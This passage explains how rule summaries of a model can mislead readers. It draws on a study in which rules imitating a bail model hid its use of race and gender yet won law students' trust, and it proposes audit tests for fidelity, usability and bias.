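The shortest summary has 158 rules, too many for anyone to hold in mind, and gives a different verdict in about a quarter of cases. A summary can also mislead an individual applicant. From one merged rule, a rejected applicant could conclude that they needed a better score on a combined measure of risk, but one of the four original rules it covered rejected applicants even with a high score. The program lets users open a merged rule and see the originals, which would reveal the exception, but Adilova and colleagues did not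 test whether people find such exceptions.

Summaries worked better on fetal heart monitoring records. A single condition correctly described 881 of 1,700 cases, with 97 percent fidelity. A reader could start with a rule like this and consult the detailed rules only for the remaining cases.

### Accurate rules that win undeserved trust

A short, consistent set of rules can closely match a model's outputs and still lead people to the wrong conclusion about the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) asked 47 law students which facts a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

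The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They wrote three sets of rules that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the sets of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
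| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each version had only about ten students, but the contrast is very large. Fidelity was nearly equal across versions, so it can't explain the contrast. The students also knew that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

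Rules can hide a model's use of race and gender because other facts about a defendant can stand in for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the rules match every decision the model makes. If two inputs always have the same value, a rule that uses the acceptable one will give the same verdicts as a model that uses the forbidden one.

Fairwashing hides a model's bias by making the rules' verdicts fairer than the model's. The bail rules, however, copied almost all of the model's verdicts, so they would mostly preserve a large racial gap in its decisions. An auditor could find that gap by comparing how often each group received an unfavourable verdict, but not by reading the list of inputs.

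Letting users ask for rules about particular groups may help them catch errors. Six other students were able to ask for separate rules for defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. But six people are too few to establish much, and users have to know which groups to ask about.

### What an audit should test

An audit has to test both the rules and whether readers can apply them. A program can first check for contradictions, redundant conditions and cases that no rule covers. Readers can then apply the rules to new cases, and the auditor can compare their answers with those a computer gets from the same rules. If the answers often differ, the wording or length of the rules is at fault, even if the rules closely match the model's judgments.

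The auditor should separately test whether people can predict the model's verdicts, by showing one group the rules and another only examples of the verdicts. The difference in the groups' accuracy shows how much the rules help, which the GloVE study couldn't measure. The test should include cases where the rules and the model disagree, to check whether people know when not to rely on the rules. If people will work from memory, the auditor should test them without the rules in front of them.

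To test whether readers can spot errors, the auditor can include verdicts that are known to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 verdicts are wrong. A reader who accepts all 100 judges 80 correctly. A reader who flags 15 of the wrong verdicts and 8 of the correct ones judges 87 correctly, only seven more, despite catching three-quarters of the errors. The auditor should therefore report the share of errors caught separately from the share of correct verdicts wrongly flagged. The apartment experiments suggest that the auditor could also compare readers who see the rules at once with readers who first give their own verdict, and try warnings on unusual cases.

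None of these tests would reveal that the bail model uses race. To detect that, the auditor has to change only the race in a set of records, rerun the model and count how many verdicts change. This detects direct use of race but not the use of a stand-in such as a postcode, so the auditor also needs to compare verdicts between racial groups.
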